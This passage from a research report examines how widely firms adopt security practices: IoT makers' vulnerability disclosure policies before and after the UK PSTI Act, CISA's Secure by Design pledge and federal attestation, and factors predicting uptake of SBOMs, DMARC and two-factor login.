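However, this second calculation is biased in the opposite direction. The 2022 list left out the 121 makers, few of which had policies, while the 2025 list included most of them. The rate would have risen more if the list had stayed the same. Following the same makers from one year to the next is fairer.

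**2022 to 2023.** The rate on the old list rose by about 4 points.

From 2023 to 2024, the share of listed makers with a vulnerability disclosure policy rose by 11.6 points, from 107 of 446 to 163 of 458. Copper Horse added 34 makers to the list and removed 22, so 424 were on both lists. At most 107 of those 424 had a policy in 2023. If the added makers had policies at the same rate as the others, about 12 of them had one, which leaves 151 among the 424, a gain of at least 10 points. Even if all 34 added makers had a policy, the gain among the 424 was at least 22 makers, or 5.2 points.

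Of the 423 makers on both the 2024 and 2025 lists, 24 gained a disclosure policy and five lost theirs, a net gain of 19, or 4.5 percentage points.

The disclosure rate most likely jumped once, in the year the rules took effect, and then returned to its earlier pace of growth. If it would otherwise have risen by its usual 4.4 points, the extra rise in 2024 was about 6 points, or roughly 25 makers. One of them is a correction, because the 2023 count missed Dyson's existing policy.

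Even a clear jump in 2024 would not prove that the UK law caused it, because the EU adopted the Cyber Resilience Act that year. Makers had also known since at least 2022 that the UK law was coming, and some may have acted early, so the counts from before 2024 do not measure purely voluntary behaviour.

### Policies that state timelines

The second test is stronger evidence because the UK rules specifically require the detail it covers. The share of makers that passed it rose from 9.42% in 2023 to 21.18% in 2024 and 27.70% (136 of 491) in 2025.

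Counting only makers that have a policy avoids the problem of the changing list, because adding makers without one doesn't affect the result. The share of policies that gave timelines was 38% in 2022, 39% in 2023, 60% in 2024 and 68% in 2025. From 2023 to 2025, the number of makers whose policies gave timelines rose from 42 to 136, while the number whose policies didn't went from 65 to 63. All of the net growth was therefore in policies with timelines, which the law requires.

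General enthusiasm for disclosure would probably have produced more policies of both kinds. Some makers also referred to the law directly, such as Casio, which had no policy in 2023 and named its new page after the PSTI Act. Panesar and colleagues found that new adopters often put their policies in the legal section of a website, or where only a search engine would find them. They think makers such as Devialet and Weber adopted policies because of legislation like the UK's.

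The law is unlikely to be the only cause. The share of policies with timelines had already risen from 6% in 2020 to 38% in 2022, before any legal duty applied. The 2020 European standard and early preparation for the law may have contributed.

Passing this test does not show that a maker complies with the law. Neve and Rogers gave the watchmaker Citizen a pass, but noted that its policy covered only an app and seemed to fall short of the Act. The test also requires a formal policy, so a maker could fail it and still meet the UK rules by providing a contact point and clearly stating its response times.

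### What a global list can show about a UK law

The UK rules apply to products sold in the UK, but Copper Horse's list includes makers that may sell only in Latin America or Asia. Including them makes the law's measured effect smaller. If half of the makers sold in the UK and the law raised their rate by 20 points without affecting the others, the rate for the whole list would rise by only 0.5 × 20 = 10 points.

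The UK law could also affect makers and customers in other countries. A company with one website for all countries will usually publish one policy, so a UK rule can help a researcher in Texas. This makes other countries an imperfect comparison group, because their rates may have risen partly due to the law.

For the same reason, the share of makers without a policy is not the share that breaks the law. The IoT Security Foundation (2023) stated in its launch notice for the 2023 edition that 76.01% of makers and retailers did not yet comply with the coming legislation. That figure was the share of makers without a policy, wherever they sold their products, and it left out the 14.57% of makers that had a policy but gave no timelines.

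Regional differences give some support for an effect of the law. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of makers with a policy rose by 21 points among those headquartered in Europe, from 18.81% to 39.83%, compared with about 9 points in both North America and Asia. European makers are probably more likely to sell in the UK, but they are also more likely to sell in the EU, so the Cyber Resilience Act could explain part of the difference.

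### Checks at retailers

Copper Horse also samples the makers of popular connected products at individual retailers, so its count better reflects what British shoppers can buy. The PSTI Act also gives retailers duties. ITPro's *What is the PSTI Act and what are its implications?* reports that John Lewis and other large companies were telling suppliers to make their products comply, while makers outside the UK knew little about the Act.

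In 2025, all 15 makers sampled at each of three UK retailers (Currys, John Lewis and Argos) had a vulnerability disclosure policy. Copper Horse added more UK shops in 2024, so the table uses only the three it sampled in all three years. In a blog post, John Moor, who runs the IoT Security Foundation, called the retailer results the "direct impact" of the UK rules (Moor 2026). The comparison with other countries is less clear.

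| Retailers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Amazon UK, Currys, John Lewis | 56% | 69% | 87% |
| EU: five retailers | 57% | 61% | 77% |
| US: Best Buy, Target, Walmart | 38% | 45% | 78% |

In the first year of the law, the share of makers with a disclosure policy rose by 13 points in the UK, 5 in the EU and 7 in the US. The larger UK rise is what one would expect if the law worked, but the samples are small. The UK count went from 23 of 41 makers to 31 of 45, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Over two years the US share rose more than the UK share, although the US federal scheme for labelling secure devices is voluntary.

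A change in method probably exaggerates the US rise. In 2025 the researchers limited each retailer to 15 makers, which cut Walmart's sample from 29 to 15. Walmart's rate rose from 28% to 73%, perhaps because the shorter list left out obscure brands. Popular brands do well in the US anyway. Consumer Reports' *Who Ya' Gonna Call?* found that 72% of 75 makers of popular connected devices had an easily found way to report a flaw.

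The three perfect scores may overstate the law's effect on device makers. John Lewis was already at 90% in 2023, before the rules applied. A retailer can also raise its score by dropping makers without a policy, which benefits shoppers but doesn't change any maker's behaviour. Amazon UK, which has a much wider range of sellers, reached only 60%.

Any effect the law had seems to have come without public penalties. OPSS, the UK's product safety regulator, listed no action under the connected-product rules among the enforcement actions it published for October 2025 to March 2026, though the list may omit private warnings. The official guidance, *Regulations*, sets out a "pragmatic and proportionate" approach that takes account of how new the law is.

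### New makers and makers that went backwards

Of the 68 makers that Copper Horse added in 2025, 16 (24%) had a vulnerability disclosure policy, compared with 183 (43%) of the 423 already on its list. The lower rate is a better starting estimate for a device maker that nobody has studied. Some of the added makers are hard to identify. Walmart's website, for example, offered a vehicle tracker with no brand name, so a researcher who found a flaw in it would have nobody to report it to.

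The newcomers' rate was still far above the 5% that Copper Horse found among the makers it added in 2023. The researchers introduced a new way of sampling products on Amazon and AliExpress in 2025, which may explain part of the increase.

Makers that stay on the list have had longer to adopt a policy, and those whose businesses fail drop off it. In 2025 Copper Horse removed 35 makers that had stopped selling connected products or whose websites no longer worked. If such makers are less likely to have a policy, removing them raises the adoption rate even when no remaining maker adopts one.

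These changes make long-range forecasts unstable. In *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2022* (January 2023), Panesar, Neve and Rogers projected that all makers would have a policy by 2039 if the pace continued. The projected date moved to 2045 in the 2024 edition and to about 2040 in the 2025 edition. A straight-line projection also assumes that the last makers will adopt a policy as readily as the first, which is unlikely because some of them do not have a website.

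In the 2025 count, after the law took effect, Rachio, Ruark, Tefal and two Yamaha entries no longer had a policy. Both Yamaha entries had previously passed the stricter test. Tefal's product manuals still gave the web address of its policy, but the page had disappeared, apparently after its parent company moved parts of its website. The researchers do not explain the other cases. A year earlier, they had found that Canary no longer had a policy or a contact address.

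The five makers that lost their policies in 2025 were about 3% of the 163 that had one in 2024. At that rate, about 7% would lose theirs over two and a half years. Weir and colleagues reported a 13% loss rate for mandatory code review between BSIMM assessments a median of two and a half years apart. A web page takes much less work to maintain than a review of every code change, so it is unsurprising that firms abandon it less often. Tefal's case suggests that a firm can also lose a policy by accident if nobody checks that the page still works.

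## Public pledges and signed attestations

When firms sign a public pledge, researchers have a list of names and know the date by which each firm should have acted, whereas Copper Horse had to build its own list of device makers before it could count their policies. Researchers can count how many signatories published an account of what they did, and how many of those accounts an outsider checked. Several hundred firms have signed the US government's main pledge on software security. At least 15 have publicly described their progress, and nobody appears to have checked their accounts systematically.

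### The Secure by Design pledge

CISA launched the pledge in May 2024 with 68 software makers. According to CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge*, it covers software for organisations, including cloud services, and leaves out physical products. Each signatory promises a good-faith effort, over the year after it signs, towards seven goals:

1. Increase the use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.
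2. Reduce default passwords that are the same on every copy of a product.
3. Reduce at least one whole class of flaws, such as cross-site scripting.
4. Get more customers to install security patches.
5. Publish a vulnerability disclosure policy.
6. Publish complete and timely public records of flaws.
7. Give customers better evidence of break-ins, such as activity logs.

Signatories have a lot of discretion. A firm may start with some of its products and publish a plan for the rest. For several goals, CISA lets a firm demonstrate progress by publishing a blog post that describes what it has done.

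Under CISA's pledge, a firm that makes measurable progress should document it publicly within the year. CISA only encourages a firm that makes no measurable progress to explain what it tried, and the firm can do so privately. A firm's public silence therefore doesn't prove that it broke its promise. CISA states that the pledge is not legally binding and that the agency neither enforces it nor verifies compliance.

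About six months after the launch, 248 companies had signed, according to The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*. An undated copy of CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* lists 267. Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), which a security company updated in July 2026, gives the latest figure, 367. The post wrongly treats the federal attestation rules as still in force, so its count may be unreliable. If it is right, 180 companies joined in the first six months and only 119 in the next 20 months.

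### How many signatories reported progress

In October 2024 Jack Cable, who helped lead the pledge at CISA, told The Record that "maybe 15 or so" reports showed concrete, measurable progress. Fifteen is 6% of the 248 signatories, but none had reached its deadline yet. The reports may have come from fewer than 15 companies, since some firms publish several.

By June 2025, the year had ended for the first 68 signatories, and CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* listed ten companies: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Beyond Identity, Citrix, Chainguard, Cloudflare, Fortinet, Microsoft, Rubrik, Snowflake and Versasec. If all ten signed at the launch, they make up 15% of the first 68 signatories. They make up 4% of all 267 signatories, but many of those firms still had time left in their year.

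Both figures also leave out companies that reported progress without appearing on CISA's page. Bradbury's *Okta’s Secure by Design Pledge*, a one-year report from the login company Okta, covers all seven goals and describes changes such as requiring multi-factor authentication for every administrator. Bugcrowd, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, named Tenable, Trend Micro and Vanta as signatories that had shared their progress. Sophos described its progress in The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge*. Adding these five raises the total to 15 companies, or 5.6% of 267.

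The page was probably incomplete because CISA relied partly on companies to send in their reports. Cable expected customers to conclude that a signatory with no updates on the page had not followed through, but Okta's absence shows that they could not safely do so.

A rough estimate of the true number is possible. The Record and Bugcrowd named eight signatories that had described their progress, and CISA's page listed three of them (AWS, Fortinet and Microsoft). If the page included the same share of all reporting companies, the total would be

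10 ÷ (3/8) ≈ 27 companies, or about 10% of 267.

Eight companies are too few for a reliable estimate. Allowing for chance, the total could be anywhere from 15 to more than 100. The estimate is also probably too low if both journalists and CISA paid more attention to well-known companies.

Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, was more optimistic. He wrote that most of the nearly 300 signatories had made "significant strides" in documenting their progress, which would mean about 150 companies, but he gave no count. Bugcrowd, which sells help with the fifth goal and so gains from pressure on signatories, wrote that many had shared nothing tangible after six months.

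CISA decided not to remove companies that fail to report. Cable wanted the public to be able to see who had followed through. Keeping these companies also helps researchers, because removing them would raise the reporting rate without any change in behaviour, as happens when Copper Horse drops failed device makers from its list.

### Which goals an outsider can check

Cable told The Record that CISA was collecting its own data on two goals, vulnerability disclosure policies and public records of flaws. He said other goals, such as those on default passwords and classes of flaws, had no single source of data, so CISA would look to the companies' own reports. An outsider with access to a product could check part of every goal but would have to rely on the firm's own statements for the rest.

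| Goal | What an outsider could check | What the firm would have to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Whether new accounts must use it | The share of users who have it |
| Default passwords | Whether a product the tester buys has one | How many other products do |
| Classes of flaws | The types of flaw in public records | Flaws it fixed without a public record |
| Security patches | Whether updates install automatically | The share of customers who are up to date |
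| Disclosure policy | Whether it exists and what it promises | How it handles the reports it receives |
| Records of flaws | Whether each record is complete | Serious flaws it never published |
| Evidence of break-ins | Which logs the basic product includes | Whether the logs miss important events |

The fifth goal is the easiest to check. It requires a policy that authorises the public to test the firm's products, promises not to take legal action against people who follow it in good faith, gives a clear reporting channel and allows public disclosure. This is stricter than Copper Horse's main test, which a maker can pass without promising legal protection.

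The sixth goal is nearly as easy to check. It requires every public record of a flaw to give the type of weakness and a standard name for the affected product. Bradbury's report repeats this requirement and explains when Okta publishes a record, but does not state whether Okta's records contain both fields. A researcher could check them in an afternoon.

Counting flaws is less useful for the third goal. CISA warns that a firm working hard to remove a class of flaws may publish more records in the short term because it finds more flaws. If the number rose after a year, a researcher could not tell whether the firm was succeeding or failing.

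Cable said CISA would find a civil-society organisation to give an outside view of signatories' progress, because CISA did not want to both organise the pledge and judge who had met it. He said CISA also intended to publish its own reports, using the data on disclosure policies and records of flaws. Neither the outside view nor CISA's reports appear to have come out by early December 2026.

Two former leaders of the Secure by Design initiative have since founded a non-profit that could do such work. They had helped persuade hundreds of companies to sign the pledge, according to *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, Zabierek and Lord (2026) said they would measure the state of software security, but they did not announce a review of the pledge. Independent scoring of public promises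 is feasible. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored AI companies on theirs, with results from 13.3% to 83.3%.

Without a review, customers are the most likely to check whether firms keep their pledges. Bright Defense advises buyers to ask signatories for evidence on each goal. A CyberScoop commentary, *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire* (2026), makes a similar case about an August 2026 letter on cyber defence, which more than 200 companies signed and which has no binding targets. Questionnaires would get more firms to answer, but their answers would still be only reported uptake unless buyers asked for records.

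### What signatories had already done

Progress reports are also weak evidence of how far the pledge changed firms' behaviour, because several signatories had met some of the goals before they signed. The Record reported that Fortinet had already eliminated default passwords and published a disclosure policy, and that Sophos already required multi-factor authentication for all users. AWS's security chief said the company was "well aligned" with the pledge on the day it signed. AWS also reported that, since April 2024, nearly 700,000 customers had enrolled in multi-factor authentication for the first time, but that count starts before the pledge existed.

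Fortinet turned on automatic updates for its entry-level devices after it signed. Bradbury wrote that having to demonstrate progress made Okta look for improvements even where its controls were mature. These are the companies' own accounts, and nobody knows which changes they would have made anyway.

Okta's report is still useful evidence of how hard the goals are to finish. After the company released a more secure version of a program that customers run on their own servers, 44% of customers updated within 90 days. Adoption reached 83% only after Okta raised the possibility of ending support for older versions. Bradbury also found that covering the last 5–10% of cases for a security control almost always took more resources than the first 90–95%. A firm can therefore truthfully report large gains while most of the work of applying a control throughout the company remains.

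Sophos's statements show how loosely firms can define success. After six months, its security chief said it had achieved the "core requirements" of all seven goals, but Bright Defense reports that in July 2025 Sophos said it had not fully realised every goal. Both statements may be true, since Sophos had set itself targets beyond the core requirements, but a researcher's result would have depended on the date.

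Resilient Cyber's *A Digital Scouts Honor* points out that many signatories sell security products and stand to gain if other software firms take security more seriously. The signatories include Black Duck and Veracode, and at least half of the ten companies on CISA's progress page sell security products. Jon Clay of Trend Micro told The Record that the signatories were a "very small fraction" of the world's developers. The reporting rate therefore applies to firms that volunteer to make security promises, and would probably be lower among other software firms.

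### The federal attestation requirement

The US government also tried a stronger form of promise, the signed statement. In May 2021, Executive Order 14028 directed agencies to buy more secure software. A memorandum from the White House budget office, M-22-18 (OMB, 2022), then required agencies to follow NIST's guidance and to have suppliers sign a statement that they followed it too.

CISA released the standard form for the statement, the *Self Attestation Common Form* (2024), in March 2024. Agencies then had three months to begin collecting it for critical software, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Approves Final CISA Secure Software Attestation Common Form* (2024). That first deadline fell about three years after the order, and the budget office withdrew the requirement about 19 months after the deadline.

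Signing the form was riskier than signing the pledge. The chief executive or an employee with authority to bind the company had to sign it, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA publishes repository for software attestation and artifacts*. A draft of the form included a warning that false information could be a crime under the federal false statements law, according to JD Supra's *CISA Releases Proposed Security Attestation Form for Software Producers*. If a supplier could not attest, an agency needed an extension from the budget office to keep using the supplier's product.

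| | Secure by Design pledge | Federal attestation |
|---|---|---|
| What the firm signs | It will make an effort over the next year | It follows named practices now |
| Cost of refusing | None | May lose federal customers |
| Penalty for a false statement | None under the pledge | Possible prosecution |
| Outside check | None | Optional assessment |
| Public list of signatories | Yes | No |

An attestation is better evidence about any one firm than a pledge is, but researchers can't count attestations. Even if they could, the count wouldn't measure voluntary uptake, because firms signed to keep a customer.

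### Why nobody can count the suppliers that attested

No official count of attesting suppliers appears to be public. CISA built the *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts (RSAA)* to hold the forms online, but the government's data catalogue lists it as non-public.

Even a full count of the forms in CISA's repository would miss some signed forms. The Department of the Interior's *Secure Software Development Attestation* page told suppliers to email their forms to the department instead of submitting them to CISA's repository. Other agencies collected forms but would not upload them because of the extra work, according to participants from ten agencies at a closed meeting in August 2024. *S3C2 Summit 2024-08* (Miller, Enck and colleagues, 2025) summarises the discussion without naming anyone.

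The only official number for signed attestation forms is a forecast. In 2023 CISA estimated that suppliers to the Department of Homeland Security would submit 2,689 first-time forms a year, plus half that number after major changes to their software, according to Mondaq's *CISA Seeks Comments on New Security Attestation for Software Procurements*. The estimate covers that department alone, according to the Federal Register notice. It counts forms, and one supplier could submit several. CISA based it on past contract awards, before any supplier had signed the final form.

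Evidence from inside firms is also limited. The nine companies that Williams and Migues assessed scored low on producing an attestation, but the interviews ended before the common attestation form existed.

### Was the requirement worth keeping?

On 23 January 2026 the budget office issued memorandum M-26-05, which ended the requirement. Agencies may still ask suppliers for the form, but each now sets its own rules. According to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, the budget office called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security, kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their needs and ignored insecure hardware.

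SAFECode, an industry group for secure software development, disagreed about the burden. It argued that any organisation with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements already, and that the form required only a statement, with no supporting document. One statement was also valid for the whole government. If each agency writes its own rules, suppliers will have to prepare a different package for each. SAFECode did complain that the form covered too few of the SSDF's practices.

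CISA's estimate supports SAFECode, at least for the paperwork. It put a first form at three hours and 20 minutes, or about 9,000 hours a year for all 2,689. That leaves out the cost of changing how a firm works, and it seems too low for older products. At a meeting of 17 companies in March 2025, one participant described trying to attest for a build system that had been running for more than 30 years. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025) reports that gathering the documents was "a nightmare". The burden was probably light for firms that already met the requirements and heavy for the rest, which the government most needed to change.

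The budget office was right that the process was unproven. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of suppliers' practices before and after they signed, or checked a sample of the signed statements. This lack of evidence doesn't show that the requirement failed. In March 2025, some of the companies thought the requirement had helped, because a chief executive who has to sign takes an interest in security. Black Duck credited it with part of the recent rise in SBOMs.

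The claim that suppliers put compliance first has better support. Participants told Lin and colleagues that many companies did the minimum. One described a well-known loophole in which a company avoided giving a product a new version number, because products released before a certain date needed no attestation. The chief executive also attested only to the best of their knowledge, which left room for interpretation. Officials told Miller and colleagues that some companies had made their projects open source to avoid the attestation form. The officials welcomed this because anyone could then inspect the code.

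The government could have tested the statements at modest cost. SAFECode notes that a mature development process produces records of what a firm did. Agencies could have asked a random sample of suppliers for a few of these records each, and firms that had not followed the practices would have struggled to provide them. But officials at the August 2024 meeting did not know which agency had the resources to enforce the rules.

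Agencies will probably get less from suppliers now that the common requirement is gone. In July 2025, while it was still in force, officials from six agencies described how suppliers resisted requests for SBOMs (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026, *S3C2 Summit 2025-07*). Suppliers sent partial lists or argued that no direct government requirement obliged them to send full ones. One official overcame this by using their agency's size as leverage. Small agencies do not have that option, and some software has no alternative supplier.

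## Which factors predicted uptake

Eight factors might explain why some firms follow a guideline and others do not. One is pressure from customers, such as a large government agency's leverage over its suppliers. The table ranks the factors by how strong the evidence is that changing each one would change uptake.

| Factor | Best test | What the test supports |
|---|---|---|
| Platform requirement | Rates before and after GitHub and the big email providers made a practice compulsory | Cause, probably with a large effect |
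| Legal deadline | Yearly counts of device makers' disclosure policies around a UK law | Probably cause, about 6 extra points in one year |
| Customer demand | SBOM growth among suppliers to the US government | Association |
| Firm size and resources | A survey of small and medium firms, split by size | Association, similar across many practices |
| Project maturity | Regression on open-source projects with and without SBOMs | Association |
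| Fit with existing work | Rates for familiar and unfamiliar practices in the same group of firms | Association |
| Cost | Firms' own accounts of what holds them back | Weak association |
| Visibility to outsiders | Rates for practices that outsiders can and cannot see | No consistent pattern |

Nobody randomly assigned firms to these conditions, so even the top two rows rely on comparisons over time. Factors in lower rows can still help with forecasting. For example, larger firms tend to do more than smaller ones, even if size is not the reason.

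### Platform requirements

A platform can refuse service to anyone who ignores its rules. GitHub had offered two-factor login, a form of multi-factor authentication, since 2013. In May 2022, it reported that about 16.5% of its active users and 6.4% of users of npm, the package registry it owns, had turned the feature on. GitHub then announced that all code contributors would have to use it, and began enforcing the rule group by group in March 2023. By GitHub's count, about 95% of the contributors who received the requirement that year enrolled.

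The 16.5% and 95% figures cover different groups. GitHub first required two-factor login for contributors whose work many others rely on, and they were probably more likely to have it already. But even if half of them did, the requirement would have raised the rate by 45 points, about four times the rise among device makers in the year the UK law took effect. Contributors who missed the deadline lost access to most of the site until they enrolled, a much more certain penalty than a fine.

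The second case is email. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses to publish a DMARC record, and Yahoo introduced similar rules. EasyDMARC, a company that sells DMARC tools, found a record at about 27% of the 1.8 million most popular email domains in 2023 and about 48% in 2025. Helme's June 2026 crawl found 48.7%, close to EasyDMARC's 2025 figure.

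The effect of the email rules is harder to isolate. Adoption was already growing, and there is no comparison group because almost every domain that sends email sends some to Gmail. But the count also includes many domains that send too little email for the bulk-sender rules to apply, which dilutes the effect.

Google's requirement got domain owners to publish DMARC records, but it accepts records that request no action against forged messages. In Helme's crawl, just over half of the sites with a record used only this minimum setting.

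Platforms can also enforce only the practices they can observe. GitHub can check whether an account uses two-factor login, but not whether a firm trains its developers.

### Legal deadlines

Most of the UK law's apparent effect on device makers occurred in the year its rules came into force. Surveys about the EU's Cyber Resilience Act suggest that firms do little before a law applies, even when they know it is coming.

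In January 2026, the Linux Foundation surveyed 843 people recruited through its subscribers, partner communities and social media (Lawson, *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness*, 2026). It found that 66% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with the CRA, compared with 62% of 685 respondents a year earlier. If both samples had been random, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The 2026 survey also reached new audiences, particularly in the United States and Canada, where 72% of respondents were unfamiliar with the law. Awareness therefore probably didn't fall, but there is no sign that a year of guidance and free training raised it.

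People who knew about the CRA had not learned much more about it, according to Liu (2026) in *The CRA Readiness Reality*. The share unsure about the deadlines fell from 51% to 46%. Of the 404 respondents with some familiarity, 41% said their organisation had not determined whether the law applied to it, and only 34% correctly named 2027 as the year of full compliance.

Manufacturers' practices barely changed. In 2026, 32% made SBOMs for all their products, about the same as a year earlier. The share that simply waited for open-source projects to fix flaws in the components they used rose from 46% to 51%. Of the manufacturers asked, 41% expected to comply fully by December 2027 and 39% did not know when they would.

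ENISA's *SME CRA Survey Report* (2026) has similar results for firms with fewer than 250 employees. Of the 194 firms that answered in February and March 2026, 128 (66%) had heard of the CRA before the survey. Only 13% rated their understanding of its documentation rules as good or very good, and 11% expected no difficulty in building security into their products from the design stage. Most firms that already knew of the law still described their understanding of the documentation rules as limited or moderate.

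ENISA found that 66% of respondents were aware of the law, and Lawson found that 66% were unfamiliar with it. These results are compatible because ENISA asked whether a firm had heard of the law, while Lawson counted people who were slightly familiar with it as unfamiliar. ENISA's respondents were also nearly all European.

Awareness of a coming law was therefore not enough to make firms ready for it. Awareness may still be a necessary first step, but neither survey followed the same firms over time to test this. Lawson found that 56% of the respondents who had heard of the CRA were unaware of its penalties, which can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

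Both surveys took place before any of the CRA's main duties applied to manufacturers. Since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, and the rest of the law applies from 11 December 2027. If firms behave as device makers did in the UK, much of the change will come close to those dates. The low readiness in early 2026 illustrates how little a distant deadline achieves, but it is a poor guide to how many firms will comply in 2028.

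Official attention can also speed up uptake where it is not required. *Software Bills of Materials in Maven Central* (2025) sampled 1,445,910 releases from the main Java package registry and found SBOMs with 7,290 of them, or 0.5%. The paper concludes that the 2021 US presidential order on software security significantly accelerated adoption in the registry. The timing fits, but the study has no comparison group, and the tools for making SBOMs improved in the same years. The 0.5% also understates current practice, because the sample includes many releases from before SBOMs were in common use.

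### Customer demand

Few customers ask for the practices that governments recommend. Kloeg et al. (2024) cite an earlier survey in which at least 83.1% of organisations did not receive SBOMs with third-party software. Firms also have their own reasons to make SBOMs. When ENISA asked organisations what they would use SBOMs for, 29% chose finding and patching vulnerabilities and 22% chose checking open-source licences, compared with 19% for meeting regulations.

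Black Duck observed that SBOM use rose especially among firms that supply the US government, which is the best evidence that customers influence uptake. But firms choose whether to sell to the government, and those that do may already have larger security teams.

The US budget office withdrew the common attestation requirement in January 2026, which makes a better test possible. Over the next few years, researchers could compare SBOM production at government suppliers and at similar firms that don't sell to the government. If production stalled only among the suppliers, the loss of the requirement would be the likely reason. The difference may be small, since agencies can still ask for SBOMs in individual contracts.

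### Firm size and resources

ENISA's survey of smaller firms gives the clearest comparison by size. It divides them into micro (up to 9 employees), small (10 to 49) and medium-sized (50 to 249) companies.

| | Micro | Small | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of the CRA | 62% | 74% | 94% |
| Had never done formal security compliance work | 25% | 22% | 6% |

The awareness percentages imply at least 132 aware firms, whichever firms left the question blank, but ENISA counted 128. The gap is too small to change the order.

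ENISA also asked firms 17 questions about how they manage product security and scored the answers from 1 (no process) to 5 (a process that the firm measures and keeps improving). Medium-sized companies scored about one point higher on average than microcompanies, and the gap appeared in all five areas covered. One point is roughly the difference between an informal habit and a written process that staff do not always follow.

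Staffing probably explains much of this. In 57% of microcompanies nobody was responsible for cybersecurity, while 93% of medium-sized companies had an employee in that role. ENISA notes that the person who deals with the CRA at a microcompany often also writes the software, manages customers and runs the business from day to day. ENISA has not published a comparison of same-sized firms with and without a responsible person, which could separate the effect of having one from the effect of headcount. The distinction matters because a small firm can give an existing employee the job more easily than it can grow.

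The scale also favours larger firms. A three-person company whose developers discuss every reported flaw would score 2 for vulnerability tracking because its process is informal, although it may fix flaws faster than a company with a written procedure. However, in ENISA's separate survey on SBOMs, the smallest firms were the most likely to claim a mature process.

ENISA warns that the smaller firms that volunteered were probably more engaged than most, so awareness and preparedness in the wider population may be lower.

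### Project maturity

The most direct study of what predicts SBOM adoption in open source is *The SBOM Gap*, which Rabbi and colleagues presented at the software engineering conference SANER in March 2026. They studied more than 3,100 GitHub repositories, confirmed 261 as SBOM projects, and compared these with a representative sample of projects without SBOMs. They used logistic regression to analyse the projects' technical, social and organisational features.

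Logistic regression estimates the probability *p* that a project has an SBOM from its features *x*₁, *x*₂, … by fitting the equation ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …. Each feature's *b* is the change in the log odds when that feature rises by one unit and the others stay the same, so a *b* of 0.69 doubles the odds.

Rabbi and colleagues also bootstrapped the model, refitting it on many random resamples of the data to see whether the results were stable. Project maturity and signs of coordination were more strongly associated with SBOMs than development activity or code complexity were. The signs of coordination included structured branching, where developers keep unfinished work in separate, organised lines of the code, and active forking, where other people make their own copies of a project to work on.

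A software bill of materials (SBOM) has to match a particular release, so it is easier to add where a team already plans its releases. A busy project is not necessarily likely to adopt one, because a single developer can make hundreds of changes a month without any agreed release process.

These associations may not be causal. A company that sponsors a project might introduce both the branching rules and the SBOM, in which case teaching volunteers to organise their branches would not lead them to publish SBOMs. The comparison also does not show which came first.

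The 261 projects are about 8% of the 3,100, but this is not an adoption rate, because the study was designed to compare projects with and without SBOMs. Novikov and colleagues' 0.56% is a better starting point. A feature that doubles the odds raises a project's chance of having an SBOM from 0.56% to about 1.1%, and one that multiplies the odds by ten raises it to only about 5.3%. Maturity can help a forecaster rank projects, but most mature projects will still have no SBOM of their own.

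The same study audited 287 SBOMs and found that many were not ready for security analysis. Bhuiyan and colleagues describe a separate study of 3,287 repositories in C, C++, Java and Python that also found inadequate compliance with policy requirements. The factors that predict whether a project publishes an SBOM may not predict the SBOM's quality.

Lawson found a similar link with coordination in 12,863 major open-source projects. The number of organisations contributing to a project had a rank correlation of 0.57 with its security score, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. Lawson advises companies to invest in the projects they depend on as "a direct compliance strategy".

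The correlation supports that advice less firmly than the wording suggests. The number of contributing organisations also correlated with the estimated cost of rebuilding the project (0.52), so large and valuable projects may attract both more companies and more security work. Companies may also prefer to contribute to projects that are already well run. A better test would follow projects before and after a new company joins.

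### Fit with existing work and cost

Firms more often follow practices that fit the way they already work. In ENISA's survey of smaller firms, 43% had secure coding guidelines and 42% reviewed code, but only 35% made SBOMs and 24% did threat modelling. The CRA requires the last two for most products it covers. According to ENISA, fewer firms do them because neither fits easily into a small team's workflow. Similarly, the nine companies that Williams and Migues assessed scored highest on tasks they had taken on years before the supply chain guidance appeared.

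How well a practice fits existing work is hard to separate from its age and the effort it takes, because older practices have had time to become routine and easier. Lawson's figures for major open-source projects help a little in separating these factors. The projects averaged 75% of the maximum Scorecard score for declaring a licence and 39% for code review, but only 5% for limiting the permissions of the automated scripts that build and test their code. Setting those permissions usually takes a few lines in a configuration file, far less work than reviewing every change, so the low score is more likely due to unfamiliarity than to the effort required.

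Firms often mention cost when researchers ask them directly. In ENISA's survey of smaller firms, 119 expected difficulties with staff or time and 109 with the expense of complying with the CRA. Financial support was the joint most requested form of help, with 142 requests. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (O'Donoghue, Hastings and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 peer-reviewed studies and concluded that significant barriers, including problems generating SBOMs, held back their use.

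These answers are weak evidence that cost decides what firms do, because firms lose nothing by requesting a subsidy and ENISA was asking on behalf of the people who might provide one. Understanding the documentation and understanding the official process for proving that a product complies were each chosen as difficulties by 128 firms, more than chose staffing or expense.

Lawson's account of private forks better explains the role of cost. A private fork is a firm's own modified copy of an open-source component, which the firm has to keep up to date. In an earlier Linux Foundation survey, organisations maintained 86 private forks on average, at about 60 hours each per release. That is about 5,160 hours per release, or $258,000 at $50 an hour. Lawson argues that sending fixes back to the original project is cheaper in the long run because everyone who uses the project shares the maintenance.

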